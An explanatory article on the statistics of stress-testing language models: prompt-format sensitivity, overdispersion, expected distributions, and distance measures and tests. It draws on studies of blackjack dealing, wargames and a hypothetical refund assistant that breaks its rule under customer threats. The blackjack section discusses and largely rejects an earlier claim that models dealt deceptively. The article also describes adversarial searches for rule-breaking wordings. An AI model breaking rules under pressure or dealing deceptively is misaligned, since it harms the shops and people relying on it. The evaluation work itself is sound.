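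FormatSpread searches for the best and worst formats without testing each one fully. It keeps a running estimate of each format's accuracy, along with the uncertainty of that estimate, and uses random draws from these estimates to choose the next format to test. Half the evaluations go to finding the best format and half to finding the worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, this method came within one point of the true gap between the best and worst formats, while dividing the evaluations evenly among the formats came within four.

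The gap between the best and worst formats tends to grow as the tester tries more of them. For about 17% of tasks, going from 10 to 20 formats would widen it by at least five points. The mean and standard deviation do not tend to grow with the number of formats.

Later models still react to small changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested word-level changes such as typos and extra spaces. The most damaging of these lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3 points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its drop may be different at its usual settings. A single perturbation changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

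Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance on MMLU to perturbations, compared with Messing's 2.7% for prompt wording. Their figure counts every answer that changes between versions of a question, even if as many answers improve as get worse, while Messing's concerns the average score, where improvements and declines cancel out. The perturbations Romanou and colleagues used are also harsher. Because they ran each version once, their figure includes any random variation between runs, which is why they call it an upper bound.

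### Overdispersion

Suppose the tester runs each stress condition 10 times and counts the violations. If every condition had the same 10% violation rate, the counts would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9. If the rates differ, the counts vary more than this, which statisticians call overdispersion.

The Beta-Binomial model is a version of the two-stage model for such counts. It draws each condition's rate from a Beta distribution, then draws a binomial count with that rate. The Beta is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean rate is μ = α/(α + β), and the variance between conditions is μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1), where κ = α + β measures how tightly the rates cluster. For example, a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points give κ = 8, α = 0.8 and β = 7.2.

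| | Same rate everywhere | Beta-Binomial, κ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average violations in 10 runs | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of the count | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Conditions with no violations | 35% | 50% |
| Conditions with 5 or more | 0.16% | 2.7% |

Out of 1,000 conditions, about 27 would produce violations in at least half their runs, compared with about two under the binomial model. A tester who looked only at the average violation rate would miss these conditions.

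Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, applied this idea to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a set of tasks that require tools. They used a Rasch model to predict each success rate from the language model's ability and the task's difficulty, then let the actual rates vary around the prediction, with a single parameter, κ, controlling the spread. This Beta-Binomial version fitted both benchmarks markedly better than the binomial one, which doesn't allow for that variation. Rankings barely changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty, so small differences between models are less certain than they appear, even when the ranking is correct.

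Other data show the same pattern. *HoF-Bench* (2026) compares AI systems that search for known security flaws, and its Beta-Binomial model predicts held-out results far better than its binomial one. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, also got a better fit with a Beta-Binomial model on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) models repeated judgments by LLMs, and on one dataset the binomial intervals are about a twelfth as wide as the Beta-Binomial ones. Even the Beta-Binomial intervals can be too narrow, and on a harder dataset they contained the true false-acceptance rate in only 57% of settings.

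Extra spread in the counts can come from conditions with different rates or from runs that are not independent, for instance because a server reuses a stored answer. A good Beta-Binomial fit doesn't show which is the cause. In Buran and Čadek's data, the spread may also arise because some tasks suit particular models. A tester can check for dependence by running each condition on different days and servers.

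The same model can replace PromptEval's table of templates and questions. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) treats each template's rate as a draw from a mixture of Beta distributions, which allows more than one cluster of rates. With 300 observed answers on MMLU, its estimated distribution of template scores was off by 3.7 points on average, against 8.5 for the basic form of PromptEval. PromptEval did better on some benchmarks and budgets when it also used the templates' text. The Beta mixture doesn't account for differences in question difficulty, so the questions must be spread fairly evenly over the templates.

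### Where the stress distribution comes from

All these calculations take the stress distribution as given, but choosing it can matter more than any of the statistics. The right distribution depends on the use case, as Siska, Marazopoulou, Ailem and colleagues argue in their study of reweighted benchmarks. Testers have four main ways to get a stress distribution.

Uniform sampling gives every condition on a list the same probability. Lior and colleagues justify it on the grounds that their perturbations all mean the same thing. This reasoning doesn't apply to stress conditions, since threats and database failures are not equally common. The result also depends on how the tester wrote the list. If it consists of eight versions of a threat and two of a failed look-up, about 80% of runs will involve threats.

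Records of real use give weights that match past demand. Software engineers call sampling from such records operational testing. It can be inefficient if failures are rare, so the tester may draw difficult cases more often and then reweight the results. Suppose 5% of real requests contain a threat, but half of the 200 test runs do. Each run with a threat then gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each ordinary run a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. If the assistant breaks the rule in 20 of the 100 runs with a threat and 2 of the 100 ordinary ones, the corrected rate is (0.1 × 20 + 1.9 × 2)/200, or 2.9%, instead of the raw 11%.

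*Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) tested several such schemes on DistilBERT, a small model that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Drawing 200 reviews at random from 50,000 found about 22 errors on average. Favouring reviews on which the model had low confidence found about 79, and the corrected accuracy estimates were only slightly worse than those from random sampling. The reviews came from a public dataset, used in place of records of actual use. Chatbots that write long replies may not provide such a convenient measure of confidence.

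Records leave out whatever hasn't happened yet. A condition that affects one request in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 records. Customers may also change their behaviour once they learn that threats work.

A designed grid covers every combination of the chosen factors. For example, three factors (threat or no threat, wait or no wait, working or failed look-up) give eight conditions, which the tester can run equally often. The results show how the factors interact, which sampling one change at a time cannot do. When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of perturbations to a small Qwen model, some pairs cut its MMLU accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change alone. However, the average over a grid does not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use, because the grid gives rare combinations the same weight as common ones.

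An adversary searches for the condition that produces the worst behaviour. Suppose a search over 1,000 wordings finds one that makes the assistant break the rule in 60% of runs. If one customer in 10,000 uses that wording, it adds at most 0.006 percentage points to the overall violation rate. If fraudsters share it online and all use it, their success rate is 60%. The search shows that such a wording exists but doesn't measure how often people will use it, so the 60% figure is not a probability of failure in use.

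Luck may also have inflated the 60%, as it did when Jia and Liang kept the worst of five sentences. The tester should rerun the worst wording and count only the new runs.

The choice between these methods can decide which model a shop buys. In the earlier example, model A broke the rule on 2% of ordinary requests and 20% of those with threats, while model B broke it on 5% and 10%. If threats make up a share w of requests, the overall rates are 2 + 18w and 5 + 5w per cent, so A has the lower rate only when w is below 3/13, or about 23%. A shop that used its own records, in which 5% of requests had threats, would choose A. A shop that used an even grid or looked for the worst case would choose B from the same measurements. Publishing the rate for each condition, along with the average, lets readers apply their own weights.

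### Perturbations that change the meaning

A perturbation meant to preserve meaning can accidentally change the right answer. For example, a program that adds typos might delete a digit and turn day 45 into day 4, which is inside the refund limit. The assistant would then be right to pay the refund, but the tester would record a violation.

A few such mistakes can dominate the results. Suppose the assistant's true violation rate is 2% under every valid wording, but one wording in 20 accidentally permits the refund, so the assistant always pays it. The measured average rises to 6.9%, and the standard deviation across wordings from zero to 21 percentage points. Messing found that one of five MMLU prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the output limit cut off many responses before they reached an answer. Messing excluded that prompt. Scoring the cut-off responses as wrong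 would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

To preserve the prompt's meaning, Sclar and colleagues restricted their grammar to changes that could hardly affect it, such as spacing and capital letters. This is safe but excludes paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues allowed broader changes, then checked that each kept the correct answer and all the information needed to reach it. A language model judged 100 examples of every perturbation on every benchmark. For the four riskiest kinds, including typos and deleted words, three human experts also labelled 35 examples per benchmark. Of the judged cases, 99.8% kept all the crucial information. Changed meanings could therefore explain only a small part of the 6- to 9-point losses from word-level changes, unless the cases that lost information were concentrated in one kind of perturbation.

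Their paraphrases are harder to interpret. GPT-4o wrote them and also served as the judge, alongside human annotators. Paraphrasing barely affected most of the models, which may mean that they handle it well. But Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model might also make questions easier by rewording them in more standard language. The paraphrase would then keep the right answer but change the difficulty, and checking only the meaning wouldn't detect the change.

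Many stress conditions deliberately add information, so the tester has to check whether that information changes what the rule allows. If the shop's policy let the assistant pay whenever no employee could reply within an hour, paying during a six-hour wait would follow the rule, and the rise from 2 payments to 10 in the refund example would not be a rise in violations.

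## Choosing the expected distribution

The *observed distribution* is the distribution of behaviour estimated from the model's runs under stress. To say that it has shifted, the tester needs an *expected distribution* to compare it with, and the same runs can look good or bad depending on which one the tester picks. In the earlier example, the refund assistant broke the 30-day rule in 10 of 100 runs when a customer threatened to complain. That is five times its unstressed rate of 2%, but if the shop's employees break the rule in 15% of such cases, the assistant does better than they do. If the tester expects full compliance with the rule, all 10 runs count as failures.

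| Expected distribution | Question it answers | Refund example | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived from known rules | Does the behaviour follow a stated random process? | The assistant must pick one request in four at random for an audit | The model cannot randomise, or the prompt describes a different process |
| The model's own unstressed behaviour | Did the stress change anything? | 2% violations without a threat | The unstressed behaviour is already bad |
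| Human behaviour | Does the model act as people would? | Violations by employees facing the same threat | The people are unrepresentative, or act badly themselves |
| A norm that puts all probability on one outcome | How often does the model depart from what it must do? | No late refund without approval | The norm leaves out something that matters |

### A model dealing blackjack

Card games are a rare case in which rules fix how often a model should produce each outcome. A shuffled deck gives each of the 13 ranks a probability of 1/13. *View From Above* (Chopra, Li and Haimes, 2024) used this fact to test whether language models deal fairly. A program ran a simplified game of blackjack between a dealer and a player with a fixed strategy, and the language model supplied the cards for both. Each experiment lasted 1,000 hands, with the deck notionally reshuffled before each hand.

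The team told the model that it was a casino dealer who had to draw cards randomly. They listed the 13 ranks, gave the state of the game and asked for a card. A second version of the prompt added an ace, a 4 and a king as sample answers. The team ran both versions at temperatures 0 and 0.5 on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B.

The team used three statistics to compare the cards and the final hand values with what fair dealing would produce. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different two distributions are. The chi-squared and Anderson–Darling tests each give a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the dealing were fair. The team declared a shift if the divergence was not zero and both p-values were 0.05 or less.

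These are the main results, apparently all at temperature 0.5:

| Model and prompt | KL divergence, dealer's cards | Chi-squared, dealer's cards | Dealer goes bust | Player wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair dealing | – | – | 24.4% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.599 | 1,720 | 10.2% | 35.9% |
| GPT-4o, examples | 0.851 | 1,648 | 20.5% | 39.9% |
| Claude 3.5, no examples | 3.128 | 5,548 | 13.3% | 77.4% |
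| Claude 3.5, examples | 7.735 | 11,394 | 0.1% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3, no examples | 7.019 | 4,186 | 15.6% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3, examples | 8.116 | 4,698 | 34.7% | 34.7% |

Llama 3 never dealt a face card. By the team's rule, card frequencies shifted for every model, but GPT-4o's final hand values did not shift because their Anderson–Darling results were not significant.

### Problems with the statistics

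The models did not deal fairly. A fair dealer would produce a chi-squared value above 21 only 5% of the time, and the lowest value in the table is 1,648. The p-values are inexact because the test assumes independent cards, whereas here low cards lead to more draws and the model sees the state of the game before it deals. But this dependence would have to inflate the statistic nearly eightyfold to explain even the lowest value.

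The first part of the decision rule excludes nothing, because an estimated KL divergence is almost never exactly zero. Even a perfect dealer would show an average divergence of about 0.003 over 2,000 cards, and could never show zero, because 2,000 cards cannot be divided equally among 13 ranks. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting the distance that a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. It uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities.

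The Anderson–Darling part of the rule excludes too much. Without examples, GPT-4o's dealer went bust in 10.2% of hands instead of 24.4%, a difference of more than ten standard errors, yet under the rule its final hands did not count as shifted. The published statistics also look too small for 1,000 hands. At temperature 0, Claude dealt the player a total of 21 in every hand, which should give a statistic well over 100 when compared with 1,000 fair hands, but the published statistic is 21. Chopra and colleagues may have run the test on the short list of frequencies instead of on the hands.

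The KL divergences are hard to interpret as sizes. The formula is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

and swapping P and Q changes the answer. If P is the observed distribution and Q gives 13 ranks equal probability, D cannot exceed log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits, which it reaches when the model always deals the same rank. Treating all 52 cards as different would raise the limit to 5.7 bits. The published values go up to 8.3 for the player's cards, and to 13.2 at temperature 0, so the team must have put the fair distribution first.

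In that direction, any rank that the model never deals makes the divergence infinite, unless the software replaces the zero with a small number. The results are consistent with natural logarithms and a replacement of about 10⁻⁸. With those settings, a model that deals three ranks equally often and the other ten never would score 11.86, and Llama's four values at temperature 0 lie between 11.83 and 11.92. Each missing rank adds about 1.2 to the score, so the larger divergences mostly reflect how many ranks never came up. With a replacement of 10⁻⁴, the same three-rank model would score 4.8.

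Temperature 0 is also the wrong setting for this expected distribution. Without random sampling, even a model that gave every rank a probability of 1/13 would always deal the same card for a given game state.

### Inability to randomise

An earlier version of the same paper, Chopra and Li (2024), *The House Always Wins*, came out of a hackathon on detecting deception and interpreted unfair dealing as a sign of strategic deception. GPT-4 Turbo, Mixtral and Llama 3 70B each drew the dealer's cards in 1,000 games. The dealer went bust in 27.3% of games with random cards, compared with 1.2% to 8.7% when the models drew. Avoiding busts favours the house, but Chopra and Li also suggest that the model may have dealt itself low cards to help the player. The direction of a shift can't be evidence of deception if shifts in either direction count as deception.

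In the paper's second experiment, the model could either name a card or reply "random", in which case a Python program drew one. The models often chose the random draw, and the results no longer differed significantly from fair play. This is evidence that the models weren't trying to win for the house, since they could have kept naming cards.

The prompts also mistakenly listed both "1" and "Ace" among the possible cards, which affects the expected distribution. A model that picked evenly from the list would have dealt aces nearly twice as often as they come up in a real deck.

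Inability to randomise is a better explanation, and later work supports it. *UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) contains 448 tasks that each require one draw from a distribution. A task might name the distribution, describe a factory inspection, show a short random program or require a shuffled list. Each model answered every task 100 times in separate calls at temperature 1, with reasoning switched off. A model failed a task if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing its answers with 10,000 true draws gave a p-value below 0.0001, a lenient threshold.

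A Python random number generator passed every task. The highest-scoring language model, Nemotron-3 Super 120B, passed 32.6%, ahead of GPT-4o with 23.9%, GPT-5.4 with 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 4.7%. When the test used only two answers per task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 97.8%, so its failure to randomise was hard to detect from a small number of runs. Reasoning raised scores by at most 3.5 points in the four models tested. Asking Nemotron for ten values per call raised its score on text and code tasks from 35% to 52%.

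Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, found similar results with 1,000 calls per distribution. Ten of the 11 models they tested failed on all 15 distributions.

Language models can often describe a distribution that they fail to sample from. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution instead, it gave the right proportions. Across five such tasks, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.52 for its samples and 0.03 for its descriptions. In all three model families they compared, the version trained to follow instructions sampled worse than the version without that training. GPT-4o was one of the blackjack dealers, so one would expect it to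 deal unevenly even if it had no preference about who wins.

### Comparing a stressed model with itself

Using the model's own unstressed behaviour as the standard largely removes this problem, because a fixed habit appears both with and without stress. To test whether pressure makes a model deal unfairly, a tester could compare the cards it deals with and without a note that the casino is losing money. If the model overdeals tens by the same amount in both cases, the note has not affected how often it deals them. This is the natural comparison for most stress tests, because they measure behaviour that no theory predicts, such as how often an assistant refers a customer to a human.

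Comparing a model's behaviour under stress with its unstressed behaviour doesn't show whether the unstressed behaviour was acceptable. For example, an assistant that breaks a refund rule in 10% of runs, both with and without a threat, shows no shift. The tester also has to decide which prompt counts as unstressed, and that choice can change the result.

A change can also be a correct response to new instructions. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams of American officials in a fictional military crisis with China. One experiment compared each model's choices with and without a list of the president's priorities: protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. With the list, GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels in about 17 more games per 100, and GPT-4 chose to hold fire unless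 fired upon in about 24 fewer games per 100. The comparison shows that the list changed the models' choices, but not whether the president would have approved, because the first two priorities may favour force and the third does not.

### Human behaviour as the standard

Lamparth and colleagues ran the wargame mainly to compare the models with people. They recruited 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams, and had each model simulate 80 games. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, including cyber operations, diplomacy and an invasion. For 16 of the actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true for 10 actions with GPT-4 and 9 with GPT-4o.

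These counts overstate the agreement. With 48 human games and 80 simulated ones, a difference of up to 18 percentage points would not be significant for an action that about half the teams choose. A smaller study would have found more "matches" because it was less able to detect differences.

The mismatches are also hard to interpret. The designers deliberately built a game with no best action, so GPT-4o's greater distance from the experts doesn't make its choices worse than GPT-3.5's. The expert sample leaned towards an American perspective, and Chinese or Indian experts might have given a different expected distribution. To compare aggressiveness, the team had to label each action as aggressive or de-escalatory, which they acknowledge is subjective. For example, they counted "Preserve Status Quo/Deter" as aggressive.

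Similar averages can also hide a difference in what causes the variation. Describing all the players as strict pacifists, or all of them as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change any model's choices. Real teams of pacifists would probably play differently from real teams of sociopaths.

When a model stands in for people, the expected distribution should come from people's real answers. Jang and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate 100 survey respondents answering 100 opinion questions, and its answers were an average distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. Asking it once per question to estimate the whole distribution reduced this to 0.22. Both distances are too large for a pollster to replace the survey with the model.

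For other purposes, human behaviour can be too low a standard. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 10, it returned 7 in 97% of calls. According to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), 7 is also people's favourite number in that range, though they choose it far less consistently. Neither GPT-4o nor people choose numbers evenly enough to run a lottery.

### A single required outcome

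The refund rule is a norm, so it sets a standard for the assistant's behaviour without predicting it. If the tester scores each run only as "broke the rule" or "did not", the norm puts all the probability on "did not". The total variation distance between the norm and the observed behaviour is then the violation rate, which is 0.02 without stress and 0.10 with it. A single confirmed violation shows that the assistant does not always comply, and the tester then needs to estimate how often it fails.

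Following a rule that always requires the same outcome does not involve drawing from a distribution, so an inability to randomise cannot explain a model's failure to follow it. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could reproduce one kind of target exactly, an instruction to output 5 every time.

A norm can mislead by covering too little. An assistant that declined every refund request, including those made on day 20, would never break the rule on late refunds, but it would be useless to the shop. A norm also doesn't determine how often each of two equally acceptable outcomes should occur, such as declining a late request and asking an employee. For these, the tester needs the unstressed runs to see whether the split has changed.

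### Unexpected and undesirable behaviour

A distance from the expected distribution shows that behaviour is unexpected. Deciding whether it is also undesirable requires a separate judgement about the outcomes. For example, a threat might make the refund assistant ask an employee in 30% of runs instead of 10%, without causing more violations. That is a large shift, but the shop may be happy with it. The assistant that breaks the rule in 10% of runs with or without a threat has not shifted, but the shop still should not use it.

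Behaviour can also be harmful without any bad aim. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not predict the choice. An attacker who learns the pattern will attack the server that the model inspects least. If the choice is truly random, this attack succeeds 75% of the time. Against three Gemini models, over 1,024 calls each, it would have succeeded 96.6% to 99.9% of the time. The models heavily favoured some servers, which is a serious security fault, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they meant to help the attacker.

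A tester who suspects that a shift serves an aim can change who benefits. If a blackjack model deals in the house's favour to help the house win, telling it to work for the player should reverse the shift, whereas a simple bias towards certain cards should remain. The tester can also supply the randomness, since Gu and colleagues found that strong models can convert a random number in the prompt into a draw from a simple distribution. If a model given a fair random number and instructions for turning it into a card still dealt in the house's favour, an inability to randomise would no longer explain the result.

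## Measuring and testing a shift between two distributions

After choosing an expected distribution, the tester measures how far the observed distribution is from it. In the refund example, the assistant declined the late request in 88 of 100 runs without stress and 88 of 100 with it. Under stress, referrals to an employee fell from 10 to 2, and payments against the rule rose from 2 to 10. The tester has to calculate separately the size of this shift, the likelihood of seeing it by chance, and its cost to the shop.

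### Four measures of distance

For the refund example, the total variation distance is (0 + 0.08 + 0.08)/2 = 0.08, so no outcome or group of outcomes has changed in probability by more than 0.08. The measure treats every pair of outcomes as equally different, so it would also be 0.08 if the same amount of probability had moved from one acceptable reply to another.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Chopra and colleagues used for blackjack, depends on the ratio between an outcome's two probabilities, so a rise from 2% to 10% counts for much more than a rise from 42% to 50%. If stress lowers one outcome from 10% to 2%, raises another from 2% to 10% and leaves the rest unchanged, the divergence of the stressed distribution from the unstressed one is 0.02 log₂(0.02/0.10) + 0.10 log₂(0.10/0.02) = 0.186 bits. The drawback is that the divergence is infinite if stress produces even one outcome that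 never appeared without it.

Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, which here is 0.88, 0.06 and 0.06. Each distribution's divergence from that average is 0.10 log₂(0.10/0.06) + 0.02 log₂(0.02/0.06) = 0.042 bits, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the two, is also 0.042 bits. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Most people would find 0.042 bits hard to interpret, and the measure does not account for how different two outcomes are.

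Wasserstein distance takes that into account. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. It suits numerical scores. If every response's toxicity score rises from 0.10 to 0.12, total variation distance is 1, because the two distributions share no score, but Wasserstein distance is only 0.02. However, it can understate rare, severe changes. If 1% of responses go from a toxicity of 0 to 0.9, the distance is 0.009.

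When the outcomes are categories, the tester has to supply the distances between them. Suppose declining a refund costs the shop nothing, a referral costs €5 of an employee's time and an improper refund costs €50. The stress moves 0.08 of the probability from referrals to improper refunds, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.08 × (€50 − €5), or €3.60.

None of these measures shows whether behaviour got better or worse. If stress had cut payments from 10 to 2 and raised referrals from 2 to 10, all four values would be the same. Estimated distances are above zero even when the distribution has not changed. Two sets of 100 unstressed runs would have an average total variation distance of about 0.04, half the value in the example.

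### Testing whether chance could explain the shift

A chi-squared test compares the counts with those expected if stress had no effect. The 200 runs contain 176 refusals, 12 referrals and 12 payments, so each set of 100 should contain about 88, 6 and 6. The refusals match exactly, and the other four counts are each off by 4. The test statistic is the sum of each squared gap divided by its expected count, which is 4 × 16/6 = 10.67.

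The table has two degrees of freedom, because once the totals are fixed, two of the counts determine the rest. The p-value is therefore e^(−10.67/2), or about 0.005.

A permutation test gives a p-value without using the chi-squared formula, which is only approximate for small counts. The tester shuffles the "stressed" and "unstressed" labels among the 200 runs, recalculates the statistic and repeats this thousands of times. If stress has no effect, the real labels are no different from shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a statistic at least as large as the real one. For the refund counts, the p-value is about 0.004.

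The p-value depends on the choice of statistic. If the tester shuffles the same labels but uses total variation distance instead of chi-squared, the p-value is about 0.15. Refusals are common, so shuffling alone often makes the two groups differ by eight or more refusals, and total variation distance gives that difference the same weight as eight extra payments. Chi-squared divides by the expected count, so it gives more weight to changes in rare outcomes. The tester should choose the statistic before looking at the results, because trying several and keeping the smallest p-value makes false alarms more common.

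The tester can shuffle individual runs when the test covers one request under one stress condition. Runs of the same request tend to resemble each other, so when the test covers many customers' requests, the tester should keep each request's runs together and randomly decide for each request whether to swap its stressed and unstressed sets.

### Size, significance and cost

Garcia-Lorite and Merino define expected loss as the sum of each outcome's probability times its cost. With the costs above, the unstressed assistant's expected loss is 0.10 × €5 + 0.02 × €50 = €1.50 per request. Here are four possible results under stress, each compared with the same number of unstressed runs in which the proportions are 88%, 10% and 2%:

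| Runs of each kind | Declines / asks / pays under stress | Total variation | p-value | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88% / 2% / 10% | 0.08 | 0.005 | €5.10 |
| 100 | 68% / 30% / 2% | 0.20 | 0.002 | €2.50 |
| 100 | 88% / 7% / 5% | 0.03 | 0.40 | €2.85 |
| 20,000 | 87% / 11% / 2% | 0.01 | 0.005 | €1.55 |

The largest shift, in which the assistant asks an employee in 30% of runs, adds only €1.00 to the cost of a request, while the original shift is less than half as large and adds €3.60. The assistant that pays in 5% of runs may well be costing the shop €1.35 more per request, but three extra payments could easily be chance, and only more runs can show which. The p-value depends on the number of runs as well as the size of the shift. With 20,000 runs of each kind, a one-point rise in referrals has the same chi-squared value as the original example, 10.67, although it adds only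 five cents to the cost of a request.

The shop sets the costs by judgement, and changing them can reverse the ranking. If an employee's review cost €30 instead of €5, the assistant that asks in 30% of runs would have an expected loss of €10.00, compared with €5.60 for the one that pays in 10%.

### Borrowers and music albums

Garcia-Lorite and Merino built these measures into a procedure for banks and other companies that have to document the risks of their models. The tester estimates the behaviour distribution from repeated runs, changes the prompt, and measures how far the distribution moves. The changes, called interventions, can be close rewordings, things a user might plausibly add, facts about the user's background, or stress scenarios.

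The expected distribution for the borrower with a 40% debt ratio puts all its probability on "medium risk", so the total variation distance from it equals the error rate. The model's only error was to call the borrower high risk, and how often it did so depended strongly on the prompt's wording. Telling the model to review the ratio did not solve the problem, and some added instructions made it worse.

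The other experiment had no right answer. They asked the same Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for the best music album ever, with no explanation, 50 times per condition at each of three temperatures. Without further information it chose only two albums, Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon* and the Beatles' *Abbey Road*. These are some of the results at temperature 0.8:

| Statement before the question | Chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon |
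|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | – | – |
| The user is male | 92% | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| The user is Spanish | 80% | 0.10 | 0.014 |
| The user is female | 100% | 0.10 | 0.052 |
| The user is American | 36% | 0.54 | 0.245 |
| The user dislikes Pink Floyd | 18% | 0.72 | 0.444 |
| The user dislikes the album | 0% | 0.90 | 0.769 |

The statements about Spanish and female users moved the same amount of probability, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence was nearly four times as large for the female user because *Abbey Road* disappeared from the answers altogether.

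The large shifts in the table are far larger than chance could produce with 50 runs, but the small ones are less certain. Garcia-Lorite and Merino label the leading album "reinforced" or "weakened" if its share changes by more than 6 percentage points. With 50 runs per condition, chance alone would produce a change that large in roughly a quarter to a third of comparisons. They label the female condition "reinforced" at all three temperatures, but an exact test gives p-values of about 0.06, 0.27 and 0.02, so only the last is significant at the usual 5% level. Pooling the temperatures makes the effect much clearer. *Abbey Road* was chosen in 20 of 150 runs without the statement and 3 of 150 with it.

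Grouping answers that named the same album was essential. When the reply had to be exactly 20 words, 50 runs under some conditions produced 50 different texts but named only five albums. Without grouping, two such sets of runs could have a total variation distance of 1 even if the model's choice of albums had not changed.

One experiment tested how many runs a tester needs by running two conditions 300 times each at temperature 2.0. It then applied the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples, with replacement, from the observed runs and records how much the results vary. It drew 1,000 samples of each size and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The range was wider for the user who disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon*, because the answers were more varied. In that condition, increasing the runs from 50 to 300 raised the number of different albums seen from 7 to 11.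 A bootstrap from the first 50 runs could not have included the other four, because it only reuses observed outcomes.

How they delivered the information also mattered. In the main experiments, the statement about the user and the question were separate prompts. When both were in one prompt, or the statement was in an uploaded file, the model never recommended the disliked album in 300 runs. A threat in the same message as a refund request might likewise have a different effect from a threat one message earlier. None of the music interventions was a stress scenario, so the experiment demonstrates the method but doesn't measure how this model behaves under pressure.

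### Comparing whole texts

Some responses, such as several paragraphs of medical advice, have no obvious set of categories. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare such texts directly, using a method they call distribution-based perturbation analysis. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two responses is the cosine of the angle between their lists.

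The method has four steps:

1. Draw k responses to the original prompt and k to the changed one.
2. Calculate the similarity of every pair of original responses, and of every pair with one response from each prompt.
3. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two collections of similarities.
4. Shuffle all 2k responses into two new groups of k, repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the divergence is at least as large as the real one.

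With k = 20 responses per prompt, there are 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs within the original prompt and 20 × 20 = 400 across the two prompts. An ordinary test would treat these as 590 independent observations, but they come from only 40 responses. One odd response to the original prompt appears in 19 of the 190 pairs and 20 of the 400, and lowers all of those similarities together. The ordinary test's p-values would therefore be much too small.

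Shuffling the responses solves the problem because reassigning a response also reassigns all its pairs, so the shuffled divergences have the same dependence between pairs as the real one. If the change to the prompt has no effect, all 40 responses come from one distribution and any division into two groups is equally likely. This assumes that nothing else changed between the two sets of runs, so the tester should alternate original and changed prompts instead of running the two sets on different days.

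Rauba and colleagues tried the method on a medical question, with and without an instruction to play a role. They expected roles such as doctor or nurse to make little difference, and roles such as comedian or child to change the answers. With GPT-4, the four medical roles produced divergences between 0.20 and 0.25, none of them significant. "Comedian" (0.32) and "NeurIPS reviewer" (0.28) had significant effects, but "child" (0.27) and "robot from the future" (0.15) did not. With the smaller Gemma-2-9B, three of the four medical roles had significant effects and none of the other roles did. They conclude that smaller models are less robust.

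A divergence of about 0.2 for GPT-4 seems to be largely noise from comparing finite sets of similarities, so the tester should not interpret it as the size of a shift without checking the divergence that shuffled responses produce.

The results also depend heavily on the embedding. The team used OpenAI's ada-002 for most experiments, then repeated the role experiment with three other embedding models, apparently on GPT-3.5's responses. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect with ada-002, but all eight roles did with each of the other three models. The divergence for "doctor" fell from 0.21 to 0.07 or less but became significant because the noise fell too. Rauba and colleagues point out that "child" and "comedian" had the largest effects with all three alternatives. The ranking of the roles is therefore more reliable than the claim that medical roles left the answers unchanged.

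Embeddings can also obscure the behaviour that matters. Two long, polite replies may have very similar embeddings even if one ends by paying the refund and the other by declining it. Rauba and colleagues accept that the test can only find shifts that change the similarity scores.

The comparison in step 3 can also miss a shift because it leaves out pairs in which both responses are to the changed prompt. Suppose an assistant declines half of the unstressed requests and refers the other half, but declines every request under stress. If the similarity score registers only whether two responses took the same action, about half the unstressed pairs match, and so do about half the pairs across the two conditions. The test would find almost no difference, although the total variation distance is 0.5.

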